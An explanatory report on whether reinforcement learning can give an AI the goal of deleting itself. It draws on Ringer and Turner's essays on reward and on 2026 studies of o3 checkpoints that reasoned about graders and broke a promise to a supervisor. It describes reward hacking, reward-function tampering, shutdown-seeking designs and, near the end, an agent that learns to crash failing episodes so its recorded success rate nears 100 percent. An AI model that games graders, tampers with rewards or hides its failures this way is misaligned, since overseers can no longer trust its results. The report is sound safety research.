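# Can reinforcement learning produce an AI that wants to delete itself?

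## The argument and the training loop it is about

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program. The program acts, a scoring rule assigns a number to the result, and the training software adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers train game players, robot controllers and language models this way. People interested in AI safety have asked whether the same process could produce an AI whose goal is to delete itself. Some of them want such an AI as a safeguard, because it would delete itself once it became powerful enough to be dangerous. According to one short argument, training can't produce this goal, because it keeps what scores well and a program that succeeds in deleting itself leaves nothing to score. Whether that is right depends on what the training software stores and when it does its scoring.

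### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the thing that acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent observes something and takes an action, and the environment changes in response. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In current systems the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on many numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts.

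An episode is one run through a task, from start to end. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, Murphy (2024) defines the end as reaching a terminal state, which leads only back to itself and gives zero reward from then on. A new episode can then begin from a new starting point, and the agent typically also resets its internal state, which is in effect its working memory of the run. Murphy's examples of episodes include a conversation with a chatbot.

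A reward function puts a number on each step. The return, or score in plain speech, is the total from a given step onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Once the episode ends, the remaining return is zero by definition.

Reinforcement learning involves two programs, the policy and the learner, and much of the dispute over self-deletion depends on distinguishing them. The policy computes an action from the agent's internal state and the current parameters. The learner stores the parameters, reads the record of what happened, and computes new values for them. Murphy writes the learner as a function of the old parameters, the agent's internal state, the action and the reward, and adds that it may run on a slower time scale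 than the policy. Reward is therefore an input to the learner but need not be an input to the policy.

Learners differ in how they calculate the new values. A common and simple recipe is the policy gradient, an early form of which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, presented under the name REINFORCE. With the discount factor set to 1 for simplicity, the rule is

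$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t (G_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $J(\theta)$ is the score that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gets on average. It is easiest to read from the right. The term $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action it actually took in situation $s_t$. The gradient of its logarithm is a list with one entry per parameter, and it gives the direction in which to nudge the parameters to make that action more likely next time. The bracket in front, return minus baseline, sets how far to nudge and which way. If the rest of the episode went better than the reference score $b$, the action becomes more likely; if it went worse, less likely. The sum runs over the steps of the episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. In practice the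 learner estimates that average from the episodes it has on record, multiplies it by a small learning rate, and adds the result to the parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this in terms of supervised learning, which is training on labelled examples: the labels are the actions the agent took, weighted by how well they turned out.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ does not bias the result, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the action taken. The probabilities of all the available actions must add up to one, so raising some lowers others. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the gradient terms cancel to zero, and they still do when multiplied by $b$. The baseline is meant to reduce noise. Williams describes using a running average of past scores. Murphy says the common choice is the value function, an estimate of the return that the policy will collect from the current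 state onwards.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the rule applies to self-deletion. Suppose an agent decides once per episode whether to delete itself or carry on, and a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of deletion through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Williams works out the gradient for this kind of unit, which is $1-p$ when the agent deletes itself and $-p$ when it carries on. Suppose also that $p$ is 0.1, carrying on scores 1, deletion scores 0, and the baseline is the average score, 0.9. An episode with deletion then contributes (0 − 0.9) × 0.9 = −0.81, and an episode without it contributes (1 − 0.9) × (−0.1) = −0.01. Both contributions are negative, so both kinds of episode make deletion less likely. Weighted by how often each occurs, they average −0.09, which is exactly the slope of the expected score with respect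 to the parameter.

If deletion instead earns 1 and carrying on earns 0, every sign flips. The rule has no term for what an action means. The original example also assumes that the learner is still running after the deletion and records a zero.

Williams proved the general version of that last calculation. For any algorithm of this class, the average update never points against the direction in which expected score rises. If all the parameters share one learning rate, the average update equals the gradient of the expected score times that rate. For tasks with many steps, Williams has the environment give a single score at the end of the episode, and the parameters change only then. Newer methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) reuse each batch of episodes for several updates and limit how far an update can move the policy, but they still make actions more likely if they did better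 than expected and less likely if they did worse.

### The exchange of 2023

In 2023, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum posted a brief proposal about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task. The user suggested giving the AGI the primary objective of deleting itself, with useful work as a secondary objective, and building the best obstacles to deletion that people can devise. The AGI would do the useful work for as long as the obstacles held. Once it became clever enough to get past them, it would delete itself, at about the moment when its makers lost the ability to contain it. The user also expected the AGI to avoid copying itself, since every copy would make the primary objective harder to reach.

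Some commenters asked how anyone could specify "itself" as the target of an objective, and whether that would include copies and identical programs. They also asked whether the AGI might kill people to stop them from building it again, or destroy the world as the surest way to erase itself.

One commenter had a more basic doubt about whether training could instill the goal at all. The commenter wrote that nobody knows how to set a primary goal for an AI system at will, and that developers can instead set up a scoring function and tune an enormous number of parameters against it. To train an AI to delete itself this way, "you'd have to reward it for deleting itself, but then it's gone."

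Someone replied that this was untrue and linked to Sam Ringer's essay *Models Don't Get Reward*, which argues that training uses reward to select parameters and that the model never receives it. The commenter liked the essay but thought that, if anything, it strengthened the objection. They argued that a trained AI ends up with algorithms that score well in its training environment, and that "try and delete yourself" would not be one of them, "because if it succeeds, it's deleted!"

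People have kept proposing the idea that the forum commenter attacked. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) arrived at it from a list of examples of specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its objective but misses the intent. The post argues that an AI that wants to die would kill itself if it ever took power, and that any copies it made would also want to die. *Shutdown-Seeking AI* develops a version in which being shut down is the system's only final goal. If the commenter was right, the safety merits of these schemes hardly matter when they rely on reinforcement learning to supply the goal, because such an AI could not be built that way.

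### Two objections that sound alike

The commenter's two formulations are different objections, and the reply answered only one of them.

Form A is the claim that a deleted agent cannot receive its reward. It treats reward like a biscuit given to a dog for sitting, which makes the dog sit more readily the next day but which a dead dog could not eat. This is the most natural reading of "But then it's gone", and Ringer's essay is a direct answer to it. In the loop described above, the learner receives the reward number and changes the parameters whether or not anything in the agent registered a reward. Form A therefore needs the further assumption that a reward can strengthen what the agent did only if the agent itself takes it in, and the policy-gradient rule contains no such condition.

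Form B is that an algorithm that deletes itself cannot score well. Nobody has to receive anything for this to go through. It treats training as selection, the process by which high-scoring behaviour, and whatever in the network produces it, becomes more common. The commenter was right that Ringer's essay leaves this form standing. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Training keeps what scores well.
2. Successful self-deletion scores badly, or gets no score at all.
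3. Training therefore selects against successful self-deletion.
4. A system does not acquire what training selects against.
5. So reinforcement learning cannot give a system the goal of deleting itself.

The first premise is close to Williams's theorem but claims more. The theorem covers only the average direction of the next small step from the current parameters. As a commenter on Ringer's essay notes, this means that a model with a very high score may exist, but training has no path to it if all the models near it in parameter space score badly. Training is also limited to what the policy has tried. In Williams's algorithms, the policy tries different actions because of randomness in the network's output, and an action that never occurs never has its probability raised directly. So premise 1 should read something like "training shifts the policy towards the better-scoring part of what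 it already does". This change hardly weakens the argument against self-deletion, because an action that the policy almost never takes is hard to reinforce, whatever its score would have been.

Premise 2 conflates a bad score with no score, which affect training differently. In the toy case, a recorded zero, set against a baseline of 0.9, produced the strongest push against deletion in the whole calculation. If no score is recorded, the episode adds no term to the sum, so it pushes neither toward deletion nor away from it. Which of these happens, if either, depends on where the episode's record is stored when the agent deletes itself. Whether deletion scores badly also depends on the reward function, which a designer could have written differently. The commenter seems to have assumed that deletion scores badly under any reward function.

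Premise 4 has some indirect support. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares systems that pursue whatever training selects for with schemers, which do so only as a means to some hidden long-term goal. The schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, roughly "drop this if it stops serving my real goal". The essay suggests that if training never makes use of that reasoning, one might expect it to weaken, if it arose at all, while patterns of thought that help in many situations get reinforced more often. A wish for self-deletion that never helped with any task would presumably be liable to weaken in the same way. But this is a guess about what training tends to do, from an essay about a different hidden goal, and premise 4 claims more than a tendency.

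### What the agent would be deleting

"Itself" has at least four meanings here, and the argument is much stronger on some of them than on others. Self-termination can serve as the general word for any act by which an agent ends itself. What ends may be:

- **The episode.** The agent resigns the game, or produces the output that closes its answer. It has reached a terminal state, and the next episode starts with the same parameters.
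- **The running process.** The agent kills the program that is computing its actions, or powers down the machine. The file with the parameters is still on a disk somewhere and anyone with access can load it again.
- **The current parameters.** The agent erases or overwrites that file. Training can still resume from a checkpoint, an earlier saved copy, if the developers kept one out of its reach.
- **Every copy.** Parameters, checkpoints, backups and any replicas on other machines all go. Nothing remains to run or to train.

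The forum proposal needs something close to the last of these, the loss of every copy, because someone could restart an AGI that had only closed its own process. The phrase "Then it's gone" also fits that meaning best. By contrast, agents in ordinary training often end their own episodes, and a chess program can learn when to resign. The two goals also differ because an agent that wants its process to stop could in principle want someone to restart it so that it can stop again, whereas an agent can erase every copy of itself only once.

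A defender of form B could accept all this and restrict the argument to the erasure of every copy. Premise 2 would then be much more plausible, but the conclusion would no longer cover a system trained to end its own process or wipe its current parameters.

### Behaviour, disposition and goal

The premises of form B concern what happens in training episodes. Its conclusion concerns a goal, and the two are some distance apart.

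Behaviour is what an agent actually does. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not they ever arise; a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. A goal, as the term is used here, is an outcome that the system represents and chooses its actions to bring about across varied circumstances. If an agent has pressed a red button in a thousand episodes, ending its own process each time, the pressing is behaviour, and the agent very likely also has a disposition to press that button when it sees it. Evidence that it has the goal of ending its process would have to come from what it does when the button is removed. If it then looks for the power switch, the case for a goal is fairly good.

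*self improvement executors are not goal maximizers*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes this point against proposals for AIs that want to be shut down. It argues that agents carry out adaptations that worked in training, and that describing them as maximizing goals is a convenient simplification. On this view, training a system to "shut itself down" trains it to take some provided action X, which happens to cause shutdown. If X is removed and a different route Y remains, the system is no more likely to take Y than to do anything else until it has taken Y a number of times and training has reinforced that too. The post also raises the more practical objection that shutdown is all or nothing, while machine learning works better when the designer can give credit for partial progress.

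The commenter denied that training could reinforce self-deletion at all, while the LessWrong post accepts that it can reinforce the act but questions whether the goal comes with it. That doubt seems justified for a system that has only ever had one way to shut itself down, but less clearly so for a system that trains on thousands of tasks with a different way in each. In the second case, a policy that represented its own shutdown and searched for a way to reach it would presumably outscore one that had memorised a few buttons, so the rule would favour it. The post offers no experiment on either case.

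A system can also have a goal without achieving it in training, which is awkward for form B. It could be disposed to delete itself, or even have deletion as a goal, and never do it in training because it had no opportunity or because the obstacles held. The original proposal describes such a case, since the AGI is supposed to want deletion and to keep failing at it for as long as people can contain it. After a failed attempt, the agent still exists and the episode is recorded and scored. Premise 2 therefore doesn't cover failed attempts, because the commenter's sentence included the condition "if it succeeds".

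## Whether training makes a model want reward

The commenter in the 2023 forum thread *AI Control idea* wrote that you would have to reward an AI for deleting itself, "but then it's gone". The remark fits a view of reward as something an agent collects and comes to want. In 2022, Ringer and Alex Turner, another writer on AI alignment, argued that this view is mistaken. Turner has since retracted part of his argument, and experiments from 2026 suggest that some language models act on their beliefs about what scores well.

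### Selection in place of incentives

*Models Don't Get Reward* begins with an argument that Ringer once accepted. People give a model reward for actions they approve of. Sometimes they would not approve if they knew more, so the model will deceive them to get more reward. Ringer came to think that "give" and "get" are the wrong words for what happens. The model acts through a batch of episodes, and other software then scores them and adjusts the model's parameters. Purely for illustration, Ringer asks the reader to suppose that the model is conscious. It would wake with no memories, take some actions, fall unconscious, and wake again with no memories and slightly different inclinations, without ever seeing a reward.

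People often explain reinforcement learning by comparing it to training a dog with biscuits. Ringer instead compares it to telling a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from the ones that do and killing the others. After enough generations, the dogs sit on command without ever having been given a biscuit. On this view, training selects parameters and doesn't give the model an incentive.

Readers objected to the comparison with breeding because breeding needs a population, whereas the learner usually adjusts a single network repeatedly. One reader also defended comparing reward to a biscuit, pointing out that the biscuit goes to the dog's stomach and no part of the brain receives it either. Its taste and smell set off signals, the brain releases chemicals and its connections change, much as a learner changes a network. This seems a fair description of dogs, and it helps explain why the forum commenter's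 objection comes so easily to mind. But a dog's learning machinery is inside the dog and dies with it, while in reinforcement learning the learner is a program separate from the network. A breeder is also separate from the dogs, and with a stock of frozen sperm could even select for a trait that kills them.

Ringer's closing exercise is to restate an argument about a model "being rewarded" without using that word. The forum commenter's sentence then becomes something like "you'd have to make the parameters that lead to deletion more common, but then it's gone". The deletion no longer obviously prevents that change, because the learner may still have parameters to adjust.

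Ringer also concludes that a trained model need not have any goals, and that if it has one, it won't be "get more reward", because the model never sees the reward. Ringer's example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent rewarded for reaching a coin learned to run to the right instead. The claim that a model won't want what it never sees is weaker than the rest of the essay. People want to be remembered after their deaths, which they will never observe, and a network that has read about reinforcement learning could likewise represent reward without receiving any. Ringer does allow for something similar to reward-seeking, in which a model has an internal goal that closely tracks the overseer's score. Training would favour such a model, and it might deceive people to achieve that goal.

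Ringer used "favour" to mean that such a model would score highly, and told a reader that whether training would ever arrive at one was an open question. Another reader gave the example of two policies that score equally well, where slightly less competent versions of one score terribly. Training is less likely to produce that one. Similarly, whether training arrives at a policy that deletes itself cleanly would depend partly on the scores of similar policies that bungle the deletion.

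### Turner's case against reward optimizers

Ringer's essay builds on a longer argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without task completion to task completion without reward. In his example, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

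In a note added in September 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. "Model-free" means the agent does not choose actions by predicting their consequences with a learned model of its environment.

Turner's central example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a can. Each press updates the robot's network, strengthening its tendencies to recognise trash, pick it up and put it away. Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes these updates. Turner asks why it would then press the button. Doing so would make it press the button more often in future, but its training has never strengthened a habit of acting for the sake of updates. He suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" implies something pleasant that any agent would want.

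Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. He withdrew that wording in November 2022 because it is not true of policy gradients in general. In the essay, he now claims more cautiously that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations and shapes the network's cognition in the process. This correction fits the update rule given earlier, because the gradient points to whichever parameters would make the recorded action more likely, and these may not be the ones that did most to produce it.

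Turner disputes the argument that training should produce agents that pursue reward because it selects for high reward. He thinks the same reasoning would wrongly predict that animals pursue genetic fitness, since evolution selected for it. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent scores only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that want reward, want to reach the goal, or want red things will all score the same. Similarly, as long as a training scheme scored deletion highly, nobody could tell a model that wanted deletion from one that wanted a high score.

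Turner also considers mathematical proofs that certain algorithms reach the best possible policy for a given reward function. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of each state's value and repeatedly passes value back from good states to the states that lead to them. If taking drugs on the other side of the world carried an enormous reward, the algorithm would eventually send the agent there to take them. Turner denies that such proofs apply to real systems, because an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. This gives the forum commenter some support, since an agent in the real world can't keep exploring after destroying itself, although it can in a simulator that developers can reset.

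### Agents that plan by predicted reward

Critics of both essays pointed to model-based agents, which Turner's note leaves out. A model-based agent has learned to predict what its actions will lead to. It can estimate the total reward of several courses of action and choose the best. One critic concluded that such an agent would optimize for reward if it were clever enough to predict reward fairly accurately.

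In the comments, Ringer conceded that Decision Transformers, which take reward as an input to the network, do "get" reward. Ringer was less willing to say so of MuZero, a game-playing program that searches through possible moves before choosing one. MuZero searches for plans that its value network rates highly, and Ringer argued that these ratings correlate with reward but are not reward. The distinction is small, because the ratings are estimates of future reward, so a program that searches for the highest rating is searching for the most estimated reward.

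Other readers noted that even ordinary policy-gradient systems often contain a value function, which learns from the rewards directly and may share parameters with the policy. Ringer answered that the policy network still observes only its environment when it acts. This is correct, but then the claim "the model never sees reward" holds only for the policy, not for everything developers might call the model.

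Turner thought in 2022 that the main lessons of his essay also applied to model-based agents, though he expected the choice of method to affect which values an agent acquires. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about agents that explicitly rank plans by predicted reward.

### What Turner kept and what he withdrew

Language models later became known for reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program that computes certain answers might instead copy the answers the tests expect into its code. People asked Turner whether this showed that reward was the optimization target after all.

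Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour, both of which Amodei and colleagues included when they defined the term in 2016. In specification gaming, the AI finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as copying the test answers. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest number the computer can store. The 2022 essay was about reward optimization, and he held that nearly all the reward hacking people had observed was specification gaming.

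The two are sometimes hard to distinguish. One reader brought up a model that developers had told to make a program run faster, and that overwrote the timer to report zero seconds. Another reader considered this specification gaming, because the timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function. Both agreed that there would be borderline cases.

Turner's evidence came from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues gradually nudged Claude, Anthropic's language model, towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in far less than one percent of roughly 33,000 trials. The result is two years old, and the models were much weaker than today's. The experiment also tested only tampering, as Turner acknowledged. An agent could choose every action for the sake of reward without ever touching the reward function, and he knew of no reliable way to test for that.

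Turner stands by his 2022 claims that reward is not by definition what a trained agent pursues and that, in realistic settings, a reward function does not represent a goal. He still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal, but he is less confident than he was.

One of Turner's old arguments for that expectation no longer applies to language models. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it took hold early in training, when the system would not yet have learned what reward was. People, for example, come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But developers first train language models to predict enormous amounts of text, some of which explains reinforcement learning. A model may therefore already produce thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning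 starts, and updates can then strengthen those thoughts. Turner adds that the training text may also include claims that clever AIs always chase reward, and the model may come to behave like the AIs described there.

He has described a published result that would prove him wrong. A system trained by reinforcement learning would have to choose getting more reward signal without completing the task over completing the task without the extra reward, more than 70 percent of the time and across varied tasks. The tendency would have to come from standard training, not from instructions or demonstrations that taught the system to maximise reward. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. This last condition makes the test harder to meet than the 2022 definition, which covered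 only what the agent would choose.

### Models that reason about their graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, March 2026) examines a stretch of reinforcement learning for o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This stretch came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable. As training went on, more and more of the model's reasoning concerned how someone might be scoring or monitoring the task, even when the task description mentioned no such thing. The model also searched its working environment more often for a grader it assumed was there. In at least one test the reasoning did not get longer overall, so length alone doesn't explain the change.

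Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not regard this reasoning as harmful in itself, and they report that successful reward hacking stayed very rare during training. They add that it may be hard to tell whether a model cares about reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Safety training reduced such reasoning unevenly. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples in one test, but only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent in another. Where it fell, OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had stopped writing it down.

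Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to avoid depending on what models write by changing what a model believes about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changed too. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the original model was probably sensitive to graders. The grader and leadership must disagree because, in early trials with a single authority, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

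The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from the same capabilities training of o3. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. In another experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewards task completion, and 9 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty. An early checkpoint did so 40 and 24 percent of the time. The late checkpoint's rate before reading any documents was close to 87 percent, so most of the effect came from the belief that honesty would score well.

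The 9 percent result counts somewhat against Turner's view. Under that condition, the documents described a leadership that wanted the task done and a grader that rewarded honesty, and the late checkpoint usually left the task undone. This is close to choosing reward over task completion, but it doesn't meet Turner's published test because the model didn't try to influence the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, because both versions lowered the early checkpoint's rate. Their evidence of an increase during training comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short.

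A simpler experiment gives similar evidence. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026), the prompt asks for one kind of number, while a hint indicates that an odd number will get the reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It did so even when the hint was in a notoriously unreadable programming language. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning if it did, and in some of those cases it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

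One reader took this as a sign that the model only wanted reward on the current episode, since a model hiding a longer-term plan would not reveal itself so easily. The post's author disagreed because nothing in training up to that point had penalised the model for looking misaligned, so even a model with a hidden plan would have had little reason for caution. A model that wants reward and a model that uses reward to protect another goal would think about reward equally often. The author concluded that nobody can yet tell which kind of model this is.

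Working out what the grader wants helps with almost every task, unlike a narrow skill such as sorting trash, so training on many different tasks could plausibly strengthen the tendency to do it. *Physics of RL* formalises this idea with toy models that assume what a system learns about reward in one setting transfers to others. Turner had allowed for the possibility in 2022, when he wrote that a broad range of training tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward.

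A sceptical essay, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), distinguishes between flexibly pursuing reward and acting on reflexes that reward has instilled. For example, a model may keep claiming success too readily after a user has made clear that this is annoying. A model pursuing the user's approval, or even a careless judge's, should adapt, so the essay treats a failure to adapt as evidence of a reflex. A researcher who worked on both the OpenAI and the Apollo studies objected that models had been shown to adapt to their beliefs about graders. The sceptic accepted this and said the essay's claim was about how models behave in some kinds of everyday use. The remaining disagreement is over how much of a model's behaviour outside training comes from reward-seeking. The o3 results can't settle that, because they come mostly from checkpoints that OpenAI never released.

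### What wanting reward would mean for self-deletion

Even if the critics are right that some models want reward, not receiving its reward would not stop a deleted agent from learning. The learning algorithm's updates would have produced that desire, and the next update does not depend on whether it has been satisfied.

The commenter also put the argument another way: an algorithm for deleting yourself will not score well because it ends in deletion. As the commenter suspected, Ringer's account strengthens this version, because it describes training as a process that favours whatever scores well.

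A desire for reward could still affect an agent's choices. An agent that wants reward and expects plenty of it has a reason to avoid deletion, because deletion would end the reward. This is probably the most sensible version of the objection "but then it's gone", but it holds only if the expected reward is positive. Suppose an agent faces ten more steps with a reward of −1 each, followed by a reward of 4 for finishing the task. Continuing would bring a total of −6, while ending the episode now would bring 0. An agent that cared about the task might continue anyway, but a reward optimizer in Turner's sense would stop, because it prefers the higher total even if the task goes unfinished.

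An agent that wants reward could delete itself without ever being trained to. It might have learned to seek reward on tasks where continuing always brought more reward, and then meet a situation in which it expected only penalties. But it would no longer want to delete itself if its prospects improved. If it could take control of its own scoring, it would presumably do that instead, since it would prefer a large positive reward to the zero it would get from deletion.

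How much of itself a model would want to delete depends on which rewards it cares about. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* points out that an agent which values only the current episode's reward loses nothing if its developers retire it afterwards. By the same reasoning, it would gain nothing from deleting its parameters after the episode. Only an agent that also cared about reward in future episodes, and expected those to go badly too, would have a reason to delete every copy.

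## Whether a deleted agent can still be reinforced

An agent that has deleted itself can't act again, but training works on what the agent has already done. The deletion can therefore affect later training if a record of the episode and a learner to process it survive. Most systems that developers use today preserve both.

### The copies that act and the program that learns

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer et al., 2018) describes a system for training game-playing agents on up to thousands of machines. Many programs, called actors, each hold a copy of the policy. An actor fetches the latest parameters from the learner and plays for a fixed number of steps. It then sends the learner the states, actions and rewards, along with the probabilities its copy gave to those actions. The learner updates its own parameters using batches of data from many actors.

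By that time the learner may be several updates ahead of the copy that acted. IMPALA corrects for the gap by weighting each step according to how likely the learner's newer policy is to take the same action. An actor overwrites its old parameters each time it fetches new ones, so IMPALA routinely reinforces the behaviour of copies that no longer exist.

Developers train language models in a similar way. In the system *GLM-5* (2026) describes, one set of chips runs the model to produce episodes, while another set updates the parameters. Once enough episodes have accumulated, they go as a batch to the second set, which sends new parameters back at regular intervals. A separate program records each piece of text as the model produces it, so the record doesn't depend on the agent finishing its task. In *DORA* (2026), several versions of the policy run at the same time, so no single version is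 "the agent".

The agent and the learner sometimes share hardware. *PEARL* (2026) reports that industry is increasingly adopting separate chips for acting and learning, but *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most large-scale systems for language models still alternate between the two. The software behind *GLM-4.5* (2025) also has a mode in which both run on the same hardware. An agent that powered down a shared machine would also stop the learner, and training would have to resume from a checkpoint.

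A language-model agent's parameters are also kept separate from the environment it acts in. *Sandman* (2026) describes training on software repair, where the agent runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds the code to be fixed. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes, tests them in a second sandbox, turns the test results into a reward and releases both sandboxes. The network that chose the commands runs outside both sandboxes. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes running the model, the sandboxes and the training program on three separate groups of machines. As long as the sandbox contains the agent, an agent that erased every file it could reach would wreck the sandbox but leave its parameters untouched.

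### Scoring an agent that has stopped

Researchers already score episodes that agents cut short by their own actions. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents that write and run code to operate simulated apps. If an agent crashed its episode by using up its memory, or looped until it reached the turn limit, they scored it 0, the same as a wrong answer. When they trained a model on software repair, they gave −0.2 for a crash, a timeout or a missing solution, and 0 for a solution that failed its tests. These scores fit the forum commenter's expectation that self-destruction scores badly, but only because the researchers chose them.

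An agent's score can keep accumulating after it has lost control of its actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small simulated warehouse for studying off-switches. An agent that is interrupted there has to stay where it is until the episode ends, and it receives −1 at every step.

The one-parameter agent from the earlier toy example shows what the learner does with such scores in general. Let $p = \sigma(\theta)$ be its probability of stopping itself, with $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\theta$ the parameter. Stopping brings a return of $S$ and continuing brings $C$. The expected score and its slope are

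$$J(\theta) = pS + (1-p)C, \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(S-C).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$, the slope of the logistic function, is never negative, so the direction of the update depends only on whether $S$ is larger than $C$. No separate term represents survival, so it affects the update only if it changes one of the two returns.

Suppose $\theta$ starts at 0, so that $p$ is 0.50, and the learner makes one update with a step size of 1. If stopping scores 0 and continuing scores 1, $\theta$ falls to −0.25 and $p$ to 0.44. If stopping scores 0 and continuing scores −1, as it might when each further step is penalized, $\theta$ rises to 0.25 and $p$ to 0.56. After ten such updates, $p$ is about 0.87, so most training episodes end with the agent stopping itself.

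### Episodes that leave no record

The commenter could reply that a thorough deletion also erases the record of it. For example, an IMPALA actor sends its steps to the learner in fixed-length segments, so if it were deleted partway through a segment, the learner would never receive the action that deleted it or the few steps before.

Training systems often lose episodes, usually for reasons unrelated to the agent. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found at least one sandbox failure in roughly 16 percent of the early episodes it audited. Zhou and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 0.5 percent, which affected about 9 percent of episodes because each has many steps, and the model's validation scores visibly changed. Developers therefore discard such episodes. *GLM-5* excludes those that fail because the environment collapsed, and *MintAct* (2026) and *ClawGym II* (2026)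 leave them out of both the baseline and the update. If an agent destroyed itself in a way that looked like a server crash, its episode would presumably be discarded too.

The following calculation is original to this report. It applies Williams's policy-gradient rule to the one-parameter agent. With probability $p$ the agent stops, and the episode contributes $(S-b)(1-p)$, where $b$ is the baseline. With probability $1-p$ it continues, and the episode contributes $(C-b)(-p)$. When we average over both cases, the terms in $b$ cancel and leave $p(1-p)(S-C)$, as before.

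Now suppose that stopped episodes vanish. Only the contribution from continuing remains, and the average update is

$$-p(1-p)(C-b) = p(1-p)(b-C).$$

This is the earlier formula with $b$ in place of $S$, so losing an episode has the same effect, on average, as scoring it at the baseline. The baseline no longer cancels because one term of each cancelling pair is missing.

With $\theta$ at 0, a baseline of 0 and a step size of 1, $p$ falls from 0.50 to 0.44 if continuing scores 1, which is above the baseline. If continuing scores exactly the baseline, $p$ stays at 0.50. If it scores −1, below the baseline, $p$ rises to 0.56, even though the learner has never processed an episode in which the agent stopped. This happens because the probabilities of continuing and stopping sum to 1, so recorded episodes that make continuing less likely also make stopping more likely.

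The result therefore depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is a running average of recorded scores, and continuing always scores the same, it soon equals $C$ and the push disappears. But if the average covers many tasks, continuing will score below it on the hard ones, so the agent would become more likely to stop itself on those tasks.

Pu and colleagues and *GLM-5* both use the average score of a group of episodes on the same task as the baseline. The effect of a missing episode therefore depends on when the software removes it. Suppose $p$ is 0.5 and one agent in a group of four stops and scores 0, while the other three continue and score 1. The group average is 0.75. If the software removes the stopped episode after computing this average, the other three still score above average, and the push against stopping is half what it would have been with all four episodes. If the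 software removes the stopped episode first, the average is 1 and the push disappears. Pu and colleagues remove episodes before computing the average so that a server's fault doesn't affect the scores of the rest of the group.

Their rule applies only to faults that the server classifies as its own. They acknowledge that the server could be wrong, and that excusing a crash the agent caused would make the group look better than it is. The calculation above suggests that such mistakes could also train an agent to crash. An agent might be able to tell when a task is going badly. Suppose that continuing scores 1 when the task is going well and 0 when it is going badly, that the two situations are equally common, and that a crash leaves no record. The average recorded score starts at 0.5. In the bad situation, a crash counts as 0.5 and continuing counts as 0, so the agent learns to crash more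 often there. It learns to crash less often in the good situation, where continuing scores 1. As failures drop out of the record, the average climbs towards 1 and the advantage of crashing over failing grows. The agent would end up destroying its episode whenever it was about to fail, and its recorded success rate would approach 100 percent.

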